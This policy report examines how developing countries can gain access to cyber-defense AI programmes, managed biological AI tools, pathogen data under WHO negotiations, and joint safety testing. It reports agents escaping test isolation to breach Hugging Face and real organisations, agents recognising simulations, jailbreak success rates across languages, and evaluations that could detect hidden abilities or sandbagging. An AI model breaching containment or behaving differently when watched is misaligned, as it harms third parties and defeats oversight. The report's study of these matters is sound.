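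National response teams can help even without a restricted model. Thailand's team, ThaiCERT, told local organisations about the project's findings in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* (2026), although the Financial Times did not name Thailand among the countries with access. Such a team could also work out which of the repaired programs its country's banks and hospitals use, then help them install the most urgent fixes. Central banks could require the banks they supervise to report how many days they take to install each fix, which would show whether the spillover from Glasswing is reaching their country.

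### Applying for access since October 2026

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, so organisations can now apply instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic does not publish a list of eligible countries for the programme, although it does not offer its services everywhere. The table shows the three levels of access. Its last column gives Claude Opus 5.5's results in a test of carrying out multi-stage attacks, with 50 attempts at each of the first two levels.

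| Level | Permitted work | Maximum number of users | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | No default limit | 46 attempts blocked at some point, four successful |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised simulated attacks | 75 | None blocked, 34 successful |
| Specialized Access | Also simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | 67.6% successful with all safeguards off |

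Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. The blocks at the first level were mostly intended, since that level does not cover simulated attacks. The test provides little evidence about how often the safeguards stop legitimate defensive work.

A payments operator can get much of what it needs from Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer those applications in two days. But it needs Specialized Access to run realistic attacks on interbank transfer systems, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. An operator in Nairobi would therefore need American officials to agree before it could use the model to attack its own system. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already use, so the early partners keep their advantage.

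From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access requires a phishing-resistant login method and no longer permits long-lived access keys. A small team may need outside help to set this up.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. The programme relaxed safeguards for security work by users who passed automated identity checks, and OpenAI added more tiers in April when it released a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI then promised to include governments "at every level", but its plan mentioned only the US and its allies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*.

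In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a service for verified defenders that now has two levels. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's general models for common defensive tasks, while Daybreak Red offers specialised cyber models to approved organisations. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is, offers $1 billion* describes Red as having almost no safeguards.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
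| Number of users | About 200 organisations in Glasswing in June | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September |
| Who can apply | Organisations, and individuals for Defense Access | Verified public and private defenders |
| Largest subsidy | Up to $100 million in credits | $1 billion in credits and support |
| First priority | Makers of widely used software | General defenders; for the subsidy, US utilities |
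| Reported users in developing countries | Indian organisations | Ukraine's government |

OpenAI announced the $1 billion in September and wanted defenders to use it within six months. It is mostly credit for OpenAI's own products, so it probably costs the company much less. The intended recipients include water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and nonprofits. Many organisations in developing countries fit that description, but OpenAI started with the United States and planned to include partner countries within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026).

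Later that month OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to defend civilian infrastructure. The World Bank classes Ukraine as upper-middle-income, so it is also a developing country. Its response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, many of them Russian attacks. Ukraine's need and its ties to the West probably helped it get the offer.

By November OpenAI was also supplying NATO, ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, according to its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. NATO has used as many as 300 billion tokens in a month, enough for more than 500 scans of the size assumed earlier for a payment switch. A shortage of computing power is therefore unlikely to be keeping a few dozen emergency teams in developing countries out of these programmes.

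The Polish team's work shows how access in one country can help others. The team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers, reported them to the company, and confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had observed. An internet provider in Africa that uses the same routers can install those fixes without access to Daybreak.

The newest models still tend to reach American defenders first. On 30 November Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified US public-sector teams on a government cloud that US citizens operate, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Agencies in other countries can apply for the wider programme or hire a firm that has access. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week whether a verified firm may work for clients, and the firm's staff must operate the model and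 review the results. An approved firm in Nairobi, for example, could check systems for several ministries that would not qualify on their own.

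## Biological models and pathogen data

Anthropic and OpenAI can choose who uses their cyber models because they keep the weights. Nobody has that much control over AI in biology. Biologists use general models such as Claude and specialised ones trained on genetic sequences, protein structures and laboratory results. The specialised models help them design drugs and vaccines, but a few could also help someone make a disease more dangerous.

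Universities build most published biological models, which typically have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Many of these models would run on one good graphics card. ACHS (2026), a health-security centre in Asia, points out that developers work in dozens of countries under different rules and cannot recall a tool after releasing it. Export controls on chips would miss most of these developers, since even the largest biological models took about a hundredth as much computing as a frontier model.

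Progress in biological AI models depends more on data than on computing power. Data on dangerous pathogens is scarce because somebody has to collect samples and run experiments to produce it, so governments may find this data easier to control than code. But many of the samples come from developing countries with frequent outbreaks, and these countries want a share of the vaccines and treatments that others make using the samples.

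### How many biological models have safeguards

Epoch AI compiled a list of 1,196 models released since September 2024. It searched academic databases and used language models to sift about 34,000 results. People reviewed 72 prominent models in full and checked every entry that reported a safeguard. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of model | Share with a documented safeguard | Approximate number |
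|---|---|---|
| Frontier language models | 95% | 21 |
| All other models | 1.4% | 17 |
| Total | 3.2% | 38 |

Of the roughly 17 specialised models with a safeguard, about 11 had extra safety training, six had dangerous sequences removed from their training data, and only one filtered requests or answers. Some used more than one method. Developers documented a risk assessment before release for just 2.5% of all the models.

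The survey may slightly undercount safeguards, because people did not reread every paper to find those the language model had missed. It also left out 165 papers that Epoch AI would have had to buy, and it provides little information about models that drug companies keep private. The earlier survey in Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* found safeguards in fewer than 3% of models, but it covered fewer categories, so the two results do not show a trend.

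Some biological models need no safeguards, such as one that predicts how well an enzyme breaks down plastic, so a low rate of safeguards is not alarming in itself. Knowing how many dangerous models lack safeguards would be more useful. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* notes that a catalogue can record a model's size and safeguards but not necessarily what it enables people to do. Larger biological models do not consistently outperform smaller ones, so a rule based on size would restrict some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

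### Managed access

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes leaving most tools open and restricting the riskier ones. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, after interviewing developers, funders and security experts. Sentinel Bio funded both this work and Epoch AI's survey, so the two are not fully independent.

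Under managed access, a user has to pass checks before using a risky tool. The checks depend on the tool's risk level and on whether the user gets a copy or only hosted access.

| Risk level | Example | Who can have a copy | Who can have hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | A general model of many organisms, with no laboratory tests of its results | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
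| 3: medium | A model that designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Such users with a reason to need it | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4: high | A model that learns from dangerous pathogens and new laboratory results | Such users with a specific project that requires it | Such users with a reason to need it |

Above the first level, hosted access to a tool requires only the checks for downloading a tool one level lower, because the host can monitor use and stop it. Suppose a vaccine researcher in Kampala wants to use a level 3 model. For hosted access, she confirms her email address or phone number and shows that she belongs to an institution with a legitimate interest. To download the model, she also has a video call or shows official identification, gives evidence that she is part of the scientific community, and completes a short safety course if one exists. If she wanted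 to download a level 4 model, the provider would also look at her project plans and might call a colleague who knows about them.

Hosting would also help scientists in developing countries who lack the chips or programmers to run downloaded tools themselves. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to offer cheap computing to developers who host their tools with these checks.

Someone also has to maintain the software and check applicants for years. A university group whose only programmer is about to graduate cannot promise that, so Carter and Butchello recommend shared platforms. Their interviewees warned that foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the US government. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is building managed access into its planned Pandemic Preparedness Engine. CEPI says the system may also have an AI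 agent that watches for risky use. NTI's biosecurity expert Jaime Yassif writes that the organization plans to define the risk levels more precisely and help build a demonstration platform.

The main weakness is that developers would usually rate their own tools. They want others to use and cite their work, and many journals require them to publish their data and code. A developer who can't decide between levels 2 and 3 therefore has a reason to choose 2. A funder could correct this by asking an outside expert to rate any tool that uses pathogen data.

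### Does vetting favour well-known institutions?

Carter and Butchello accept that tests of legitimacy often favour rich, established institutions over new or poor ones, particularly in the Global South. A virologist who handles patients' samples every day at a new public laboratory in Sierra Leone may use a free email account and have published nothing, while a researcher at Oxford has a university email address and a long list of publications.

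They reply that a provider can accept other evidence, such as membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation of her work. One interviewee wanted a person to make these decisions instead of an automated check, though people can be biased too. Another stressed free or cheap access for all legitimate users. This flexibility works well at the lower levels, where a phone call may be enough. It works less well at level 4, where the provider looks for grant documents or institutional oversight, because a small laboratory may have neither. A regional health agency could vouch for her instead. Carter and Butchello expect relatively few tools to reach the higher levels, which would limit the harm from wrong refusals.

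*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes three layers of protection, modelled on banks' controls against money laundering. The provider checks the user's identity and institution, screens the sequences the model produces, and watches over time for activity that doesn't fit the user's stated purpose. If the second and third layers work well, the provider can be more lenient about the first. But some banks have dropped customers in poorer countries when the checks cost more than the business was worth, and a platform with few staff might treat small laboratories the same way.

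### Grading data by risk

Managing access to a tool achieves little if anyone can train a substitute on public data. Biosecurity researchers have therefore proposed sorting pathogen data into risk tiers and controlling access only to the most concerning data, which would leave most biological data open.

Carter and Butchello's criteria suggest a way to decide which data to control. They treat new experimental results as a reason to give a tool a higher risk level, especially if the results concern pathogens and come from large or repeated experiments. New results are also easier to control than old sequences, which people have already copied. Controlling experimental results but not sequences would also keep the data that doctors need fastest openly available. Laboratories need the sequence of a new virus within days to develop a test, while access to a large experimental dataset can usually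 wait until somebody has checked who is asking.

Biologists already accept some controls of this kind. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to register with an institutional email address and agree to its terms. Human genome databases generally have stricter rules, though mainly to protect privacy.

Some developers of biological models filter their training data, as others have done with language models. The Arc Institute excluded certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens when it trained Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, and the company EvolutionaryScale did the same for the open version of its protein model ESM3. These exclusions hurt scientists who study infectious diseases, such as Ebola in Congo, more than those who study cancer in Boston.

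Epoch AI warns that users can fine-tune an open-weight model on suitable data to recover capabilities it lacks. Black and colleagues reported in 2025 that a fine-tuned biological model predicted which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity better than the original model did. That ability could help researchers update vaccines, so the experiment also gives some idea of what legitimate users lose when a model lacks it.

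A developer can reduce this loss by publishing a filtered model and hosting a fuller one for users it has checked. EvolutionaryScale similarly offers ESM3 through an API and gives away only a smaller version. But the method depends on keeping the most dangerous data away from people who would use it to retrain the open model.

### What countries give and what they are promised

World Health Organization (WHO) members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system to a later annex. Under PABS, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Manufacturers that sign contracts with WHO would provide some of the resulting vaccines, treatments and tests. The table draws on South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, and on *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love 2026), a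 briefing for the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International.

| Situation | What countries would receive | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic emergency | At least 10% of production as a donation to WHO, and up to 10% more at affordable prices | In the agreement |
| International health emergency short of a pandemic | Options for access to products, with no fixed share | In the agreement, with details left to the annex |
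| At any time | Yearly payments from users who earn revenue from the material | Proposed |

If the participating manufacturers made a billion doses of a vaccine, WHO would get at least 100 million free and up to 100 million more at affordable prices. Africa alone has about 1.5 billion people, so the first deliveries would have to go to health workers and those at greatest risk. Even so, WHO would receive its share as the doses were made. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many countries had to wait while others got far more than they needed, as WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, recalled in Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026).

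WHO's *Draft PABS Annex text* (March 2026) would also require users to credit the laboratories that supplied the material and forbid them from claiming intellectual property over it in the form they received it. A company could apparently still patent a vaccine it developed from a sample.

None of this is in force, because countries need to finish the annex before they can move towards signing and ratifying the agreement. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave the negotiators another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (Boursorama, 2026) reported that they claimed significant progress as their ninth formal meeting ended on 13 November, and planned three more sessions for January, February and March. They still hope to finish by May 2027.

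### Who should hold the data?

*Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes competing plans that African countries and the European Union put forward in July. Under the African plan, samples and data stay with the country or a regional centre. A user registers once, accepts the terms and sends in an analysis, and only the results leave. The European plan lets countries keep using several databases, including open ones, and varies the legal obligations by type of user and emergency.

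The EU and others have argued that a centralised system could slow access. In response, the African proposal cites a similar European network for genomic data that answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. That is fast enough for many purposes, but each African centre would need reliable computers and staff to match that speed. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network, an advocacy group, objects that the European plan would let people use sequences anonymously and without a duty to share benefits.

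Anonymous use is also a security problem. In an open letter that appears in Third World Network's *Biosecurity Issues In The PABS Negotiations* (2026), organisations and academics complained that negotiators were paying too little attention to misuse as AI advanced. One concern was that nobody would be required to track who uses the data, according to Down To Earth's *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact*. High-income countries have mostly defended open access to sequences, while developing countries have wanted to trace their use (Governing Pandemics Snapshot, 2026). Registering users would therefore help enforce benefit sharing and investigate misuse. It need not slow anyone down much if most users can download data as soon as they register and only the riskiest data requires further checks.

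Registration would not make it possible to trace benefits once a company has trained an AI model on the data. Such a model may learn from millions of sequences at once, and Love thinks it is technically intractable to prove that one of them led to a particular drug. He proposes instead that governments require manufacturers to sign a contract with WHO before they can register or sell pandemic products. A company could not escape this duty by getting its data elsewhere. Love admits that governments could ignore the rule, so it would work only if enough of them enforced it.

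### Could access to models be one of the benefits?

Developing countries may end up paying to use tools that others built with their data. Third World Network reports that some commercial platforms take sequences from free databases and charge for analysing them. Access to such tools, including AI models, would be a natural thing to offer these countries in return for their data.

The Government of Malaysia's *Submission of Text Proposal on the Annex on Pathogen Access and Benefits-Sharing* (August 2025) would require anyone who uses the shared material to build surveillance technology or epidemic-prediction software to provide affordable access to it. Universities doing advanced research would offer partnerships. The clause does not mention AI or protein design tools, but it would cover an AI model that forecasts outbreaks, and negotiators could extend it to biological models in general.

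Love's plan would not secure this benefit by itself, because it applies to vaccines, treatments and tests, and a company can offer a protein-design model without registering it as a medical product. The contract that a developer signs to get the data would have to require the developer to provide access.

The contract should promise hosted access, subject to the same checks as for any other user. WHO could make those checks easier for the countries that supply samples. Carter and Butchello suggest that membership of an existing scientific community could be evidence of legitimacy, and both plans for PABS include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO. If the virologist in Sierra Leone worked in one of these laboratories, that could help her as much as a university address helps the researcher at Oxford. Scientists outside the network would need another way to qualify.

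Countries should receive access to a model in addition to all the promised doses. A manufacturer would have a strong reason to propose replacing doses with access, because hosting a few hundred more scientists would cost it far less than giving up a tenth of its production. A model's predictions are of limited use to a laboratory that cannot test them, so for many countries access would be most valuable if it came with equipment, supplies and training.

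## Testing models with institutes in developing countries

A safety tester needs only a model's answers to a set list of questions, not its weights or access after the test ends, while a laboratory that uses a biological model for research may need it for years. Testing is therefore the narrowest useful form of access, and a developer can offer it to institutes to which it would not yet give broader access.

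Testing requires little use of the models. One international test of safeguards in ten languages ran up to 699 prompts per language on two models, producing up to about 1,400 answers per language. Assuming an average of 500 tokens per answer, that is about 700,000 tokens per language, compared with the 20 million that the payment-switch project allowed. Most of the people who judged the answers didn't need to use the models, because Singapore's AI safety institute ran the prompts and sent them the results.

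### What local testers add

Developers do most of their safety testing in English, and even Anthropic's refusal tests for Fable 5.1 covered only seven languages. The Brookings essay on Africa argues that the continent's languages and varied conditions give its researchers something to offer in return for access, such as stress tests based on African situations.

Translating English tests by machine can change what they measure. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe an English prompt that asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting. The Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds innocent. Laws also vary by country. One prompt about copying a poem by T. S. Eliot was meant to test respect for copyright, but his copyright had expired in Canada, where the Cantonese annotators worked.

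Local testers can also think of harms that a developer might miss. A tester in Nairobi would probably know how scammers impersonate mobile-money agents, while one in San Francisco might never have used mobile money. Kenya's team wrote ten fraud tasks for a later exercise, including some on phishing and impersonation.

### The institutes' network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only developing country among them.

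The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint test, a pilot on a single model (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). Kenya took part in the two larger exercises that followed, the first on safeguards in different languages and the second on agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

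For the multilingual exercise, the teams translated existing sets of prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, and produced over 6,000 new prompts. Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on these prompts, and a third model classified each answer as acceptable or not. Speakers of each language then judged the answers, and their judgement overrode the model's when the two differed.

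Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe the exercise on agents. It dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi.

| | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise (fraud and data leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
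| Models tested | Two open-weight models | One closed model and one smaller open-weight model |
| Size of the test | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Average share of answers or tasks that people passed | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| How often the judging model disagreed with people | Up to 18.9%, depending on the language | 15% to 36% for one judge, 23% to 41% for the other |

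### How safety differed from English

In the multilingual exercise, safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though every language stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Japan's team found that jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

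The models did not always score highest in English. On privacy, one model scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best language, and the other scored 14 points lower. The choice of model could also matter more than the language, since the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 points in some categories.

A speaker of the language could easily recognise some of the failures. A model answering in Kiswahili said that it would not reveal a secret word, then revealed it. Both models refused when asked in English how to run an advertising campaign with an unauthorised deepfake of a brand's spokesperson. Asked the same question in Telugu, both replied in English, and one gave a step-by-step procedure followed by a short discussion of ethics. The judging model accepted this answer because it included that discussion.

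The judge often made this mistake. In one set of 400 Japanese prompts, people found 111 unacceptable answers from the two models combined, and the judge missed 59 of them. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so only its rejections were reliable. The comparison may overstate the judge's accuracy, because the annotators could see its verdicts before giving their own. The organisers corrected this in the agent exercise.

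A model can also get a high safety score because it handles a language badly. Many of the Telugu answers counted as harmless because they were irrelevant or made no sense, and that kind of safety lasts only until the model's Telugu improves. Canada's team, which handled Telugu, had only one annotator. The team suggested that models should say when they do not understand.

The agent exercise is the more recent of the two, and its results are harder to interpret. English was slightly safer overall, with a pass rate of about 40%, but this held for only one of the two models. A pass rate p measured on n tasks has a 95% margin of error of roughly

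1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which is about 8 percentage points for one model with a 40% pass rate on 156 tasks. Small differences between languages therefore mean little. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by using its tools incorrectly, so the low pass rates do not show that agents did harm in most cases.

The judges generally disagreed with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This matters because the network's first guidance document is about automated evaluation. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that such tests score answers without direct human judgement, often with another model. Automation saves a poor institute the most labour, but it appears to work worst in some of the languages that institutes in developing countries are best placed to test.

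Both exercises used far weaker models than Fable 5.1, and each reported only one run per language. They give testers good reason not to assume that English results carry over, but little evidence about how safe today's frontier models are in Kiswahili.

### Three levels of access for testers

The institutes could test a model's refusals by asking it questions, but they may need more access to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that its safeguards hide. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

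| Level | What the tester gets | What it allows the tester to conclude | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers before release, the model's written reasoning, a version without refusal training, the option to turn filters off, and basic facts about training and safeguards | Whether the model has obvious weaknesses; failing to find a danger is weak evidence that none exists | Dangerous answers and ways around the safeguards |
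| 2 | Also fine-tuning, the probabilities behind each word, the filters' responses, and the developer's testing methods | How capable the model could become with effort, and how well its safeguards resist a determined attacker | Also clues to the model's size and design, and data that retrains it for harm |
| 3 | Also the model's internal calculations, full access to its filters, details of its training data, and complete internal reports | Whether the model hides abilities or underperforms on purpose, and whether the developer's own claims are right | Also trade secrets, the filters' exact thresholds, and information that could help someone reconstruct parts of the model |

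Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks it 500 times has a 61% chance (0.999^500) of never seeing that answer. At the second level, the tester can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, so a few requests may be enough to notice that the dangerous answer is possible.

Charnock and colleagues think that developers could offer the second level now. Testers can work through an API with temporary accounts, and the developer can log what they do. Secure enclaves could further protect both the developer and the testers. The third level is still experimental, and outside testers have not tried it on closed models. The proposal draws on public information, so developers may already give some testers more access than Charnock and colleagues assume.

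A test of safeguards in Kiswahili needs less than the first level. It should use the version customers will get, with its refusals and filters on, because the aim is to check whether these work. An institute could misuse this version only in ways any customer could. The developer would mainly risk revealing an unreleased product, which a confidentiality agreement can cover. But a test of whether the model can help build a weapon needs a version that will try to answer, so the developer has good reason to ask much more of that tester.

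Time may be a greater obstacle than secrecy. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most outside tests, but Charnock and colleagues report that the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. If an annotator in Nairobi needed three minutes for each of 1,400 answers, the work would take 70 hours, or nearly nine working days, before a second person checked it.

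### What a host must contain

The organisation that runs a dangerous-capability test must contain the model, keep harmful answers from spreading, protect its accounts, and store any harmful training data securely. If the model can act as an agent, the organisation must also keep it away from the internet and real accounts, and have someone watching who can stop it.

The joint exercise on agents avoided much of this danger with simulated tools. An agent could "send" money or "open" a file without touching a real bank or computer. This made the test less realistic. The agent appeared to realise that it was in a simulation at least twice in English for one model and five times for the other. An agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently in real use.

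More realistic tests can go badly wrong. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber test in July 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that both companies have since said they will work more with outside evaluators.

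These failures are a strong argument against sending such tests to an institute with a few engineers and an ordinary server room. If two of the world's best-funded AI companies could not contain their own models, a small institute would probably find it harder, and a nearby hospital or bank might be harmed. But the failures happened at American companies, so they are not evidence that testers in developing countries are careless. Before sending such a test to a host in any country, a developer should ask the host to show that it can contain a weaker model.

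The institute can still write the tasks and grade the results while the developer or a better-equipped institute runs the model. If the answers are too dangerous to send abroad, its staff could read them at the developer's office, although Brookings points out that visa rules and travel costs already keep African researchers out of safety networks. A secure reading room in the region would help. The institute would also have to trust the host to run its questions properly and keep them secret, which is half of the mutual privacy problem.

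### What influence the testers gained

The joint exercises could not have delayed the release of Mistral Large or Gemma 2, because anyone could already download both models. There is also no public evidence that the exercises changed a later release. The organisers were mainly trying to improve testing methods, so this is more a limit of the exercises' design than a failure to meet their aims.

They also published the multilingual results without saying which model was which. A Kenyan ministry that wants a safe assistant in Kiswahili can therefore learn that the two models differ by up to 31 points in some categories, but not which one to choose. Anonymity may make developers more willing to cooperate, though these developers could do little to stop a test of models that anyone could run.

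Britain's institute has more influence. It has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and its evaluation of Mythos in April 2026 attracted interest from other governments, according to Reuters. Even so, NPR describes developers as having more power than the evaluators who assess them. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, asks developers to let evaluators decide what to publish and never to make payment depend on the findings. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for its next test needs these protections at least as much as Britain's does.

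Owning the data is another source of influence, and the network gave much of it away by putting the multilingual prompts in a public repository, where other institutes and developers can use them for free. Vij and colleagues offer the annotations as a resource for improving models, so Kenyan and Canadian public servants have in effect done some unpaid work for AI companies. A model trained on the prompts could also score well on them without being any safer on new ones. For this reason, the American company Scale AI held back the data when it built a chemistry test with the US government's testing centre, which the government recently renamed CAISSI (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

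The institute could instead keep most of its questions private and publish a sample. The US standards agency NIST started a similar programme in July 2026. Outsiders submit their own data and learn how leading models perform on it, while NIST keeps the data out of training, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Its first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety. An African version could test models on language data in the same way without leaving the data under American control.

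### Is participation symbolic?

Critics can point out that the network has one developing country as a member, while India, where most Telugu speakers live, is not a member and Canada tested the language instead. The richer members also have more say over the agenda. NIST (2026) wrote that the network's preliminary consensus on automated testing reflected many of the American centre's efforts, and promised that the centre would keep advocating for US interests there. African testers also depend on developers' willingness to share models. Brookings quotes no refusals, but one researcher, Sienka Dounia, said he met scepticism when he asked for access.

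Kenya's team, however, analysed the Kiswahili answers, wrote that part of the findings, and built its own fraud tasks and tools for the next exercise. It also found errors by the automated judge. For example, the judge did not classify an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. A team without Kiswahili speakers would have needed help to correct this.

The campaign group AI Safety Asia (2026) adds that joint tests build trust between regulators, who can then call one another and compare evidence in a crisis. This is plausible, but the group gives no example of such a call and itself organises meetings of this kind. The order of June 2026 cut off foreign partners regardless of what their institutes had done, which suggests that trust between testers has limits.

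Kenya's participation therefore seems substantial in testing but nearly symbolic in decisions about models. Developing countries can also seek influence elsewhere. In July 2026, 29 countries, including ten in Africa and twelve in Asia, signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)). Membership could give them more say over general policy, but it would not by itself let them test an American model before release.

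A developer could give testers more influence without handing over weights. It could let Kenya's team test the protected version of its next model a month before launch, then publish the results under the model's name and explain in writing which problems it fixed and which it didn't. The team would not need a veto. If the developer released the model with a known weakness in Kiswahili, Kenyan banks and ministries could at least consider that before buying it.

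## Running an evaluator's code where the data is kept

If an institute tests a model with private questions on the developer's computers, the developer can read the questions. The developer also has secrets to protect, including the model's weights and training data. A test has mutual privacy when each side can keep its own assets secret from the other. Remote execution is a partial solution, in which the institute's code runs on the developer's computers and only the results leave. It protects the developer fairly well but the institute much less.

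### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem with sets. The model's owner, M, and the evaluator, E, each hold some information. P_M is what the owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same things with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem if

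P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide.

| Secret | Who holds it | Why the other side may need it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and internal calculations | Owner | To look for problems that the model's answers do not reveal |
| Training data | Owner | To tell whether the model worked out an answer or had seen it before |
| Test questions and methods | Evaluator | To check that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits |

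The owner may have no interest in the test questions themselves, but it can hardly supervise the evaluator without seeing them.

If the owner gives the evaluator a copy of the weights, someone can steal them from the evaluator as well as from the owner. Training data may also contain private messages or material that the owner has no right to share. If the evaluator gives the owner the test questions instead, the owner can spoil the test by training the model on them. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks could also be dangerous if they leaked.

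Knowing the scoring method can be enough for a developer to spoil a test. If an evaluator judges a medical model only by the share of sick patients it catches, the developer can get a perfect score by making the model call everyone sick. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which some cars had software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

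The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on "semi-private" questions because they did not want to send their fully private ones through the company's API. Some developers offer not to keep customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this.

One argument for less secrecy by evaluators comes from Anthropic, which said after an outside audit that it could have helped the evaluators find more problems if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues answer that a developer can instead help by telling evaluators more about the model. That would preserve the evaluators' independence, though they might still waste time rediscovering things the developer already knew.

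### The five steps

PySyft is a free software library from OpenMined, a US nonprofit. It lets an outside researcher analyse data on somebody else's server without seeing the data. The process has five steps:

1. The owner puts the real data on a server that outsiders cannot reach. It also gives the researcher mock data, which has the same structure but invented values.
2. The researcher writes an analysis in Python, an ordinary programming language, and tests it on the mock data.
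3. The researcher submits the code to the owner, who approves it, refuses it or asks for changes.
4. The approved code runs on the real data, on the owner's server.
5. The owner checks the result and releases it to the researcher.

OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* describes more cumbersome earlier methods, in which researchers often had to travel to a secure site or use an interface that a company had built for a few kinds of question. With PySyft, a researcher in Accra could study a dataset in Paris without needing a visa to go there.

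Both sides still have to trust someone. The owner relies on its reviewer to notice code that smuggles out records. For example, an analysis could report an average whose last eight decimal places encode a patient's identity number. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which an AI model can apply the owner's rules to incoming requests. This would save staff time, but the model might also miss such code.

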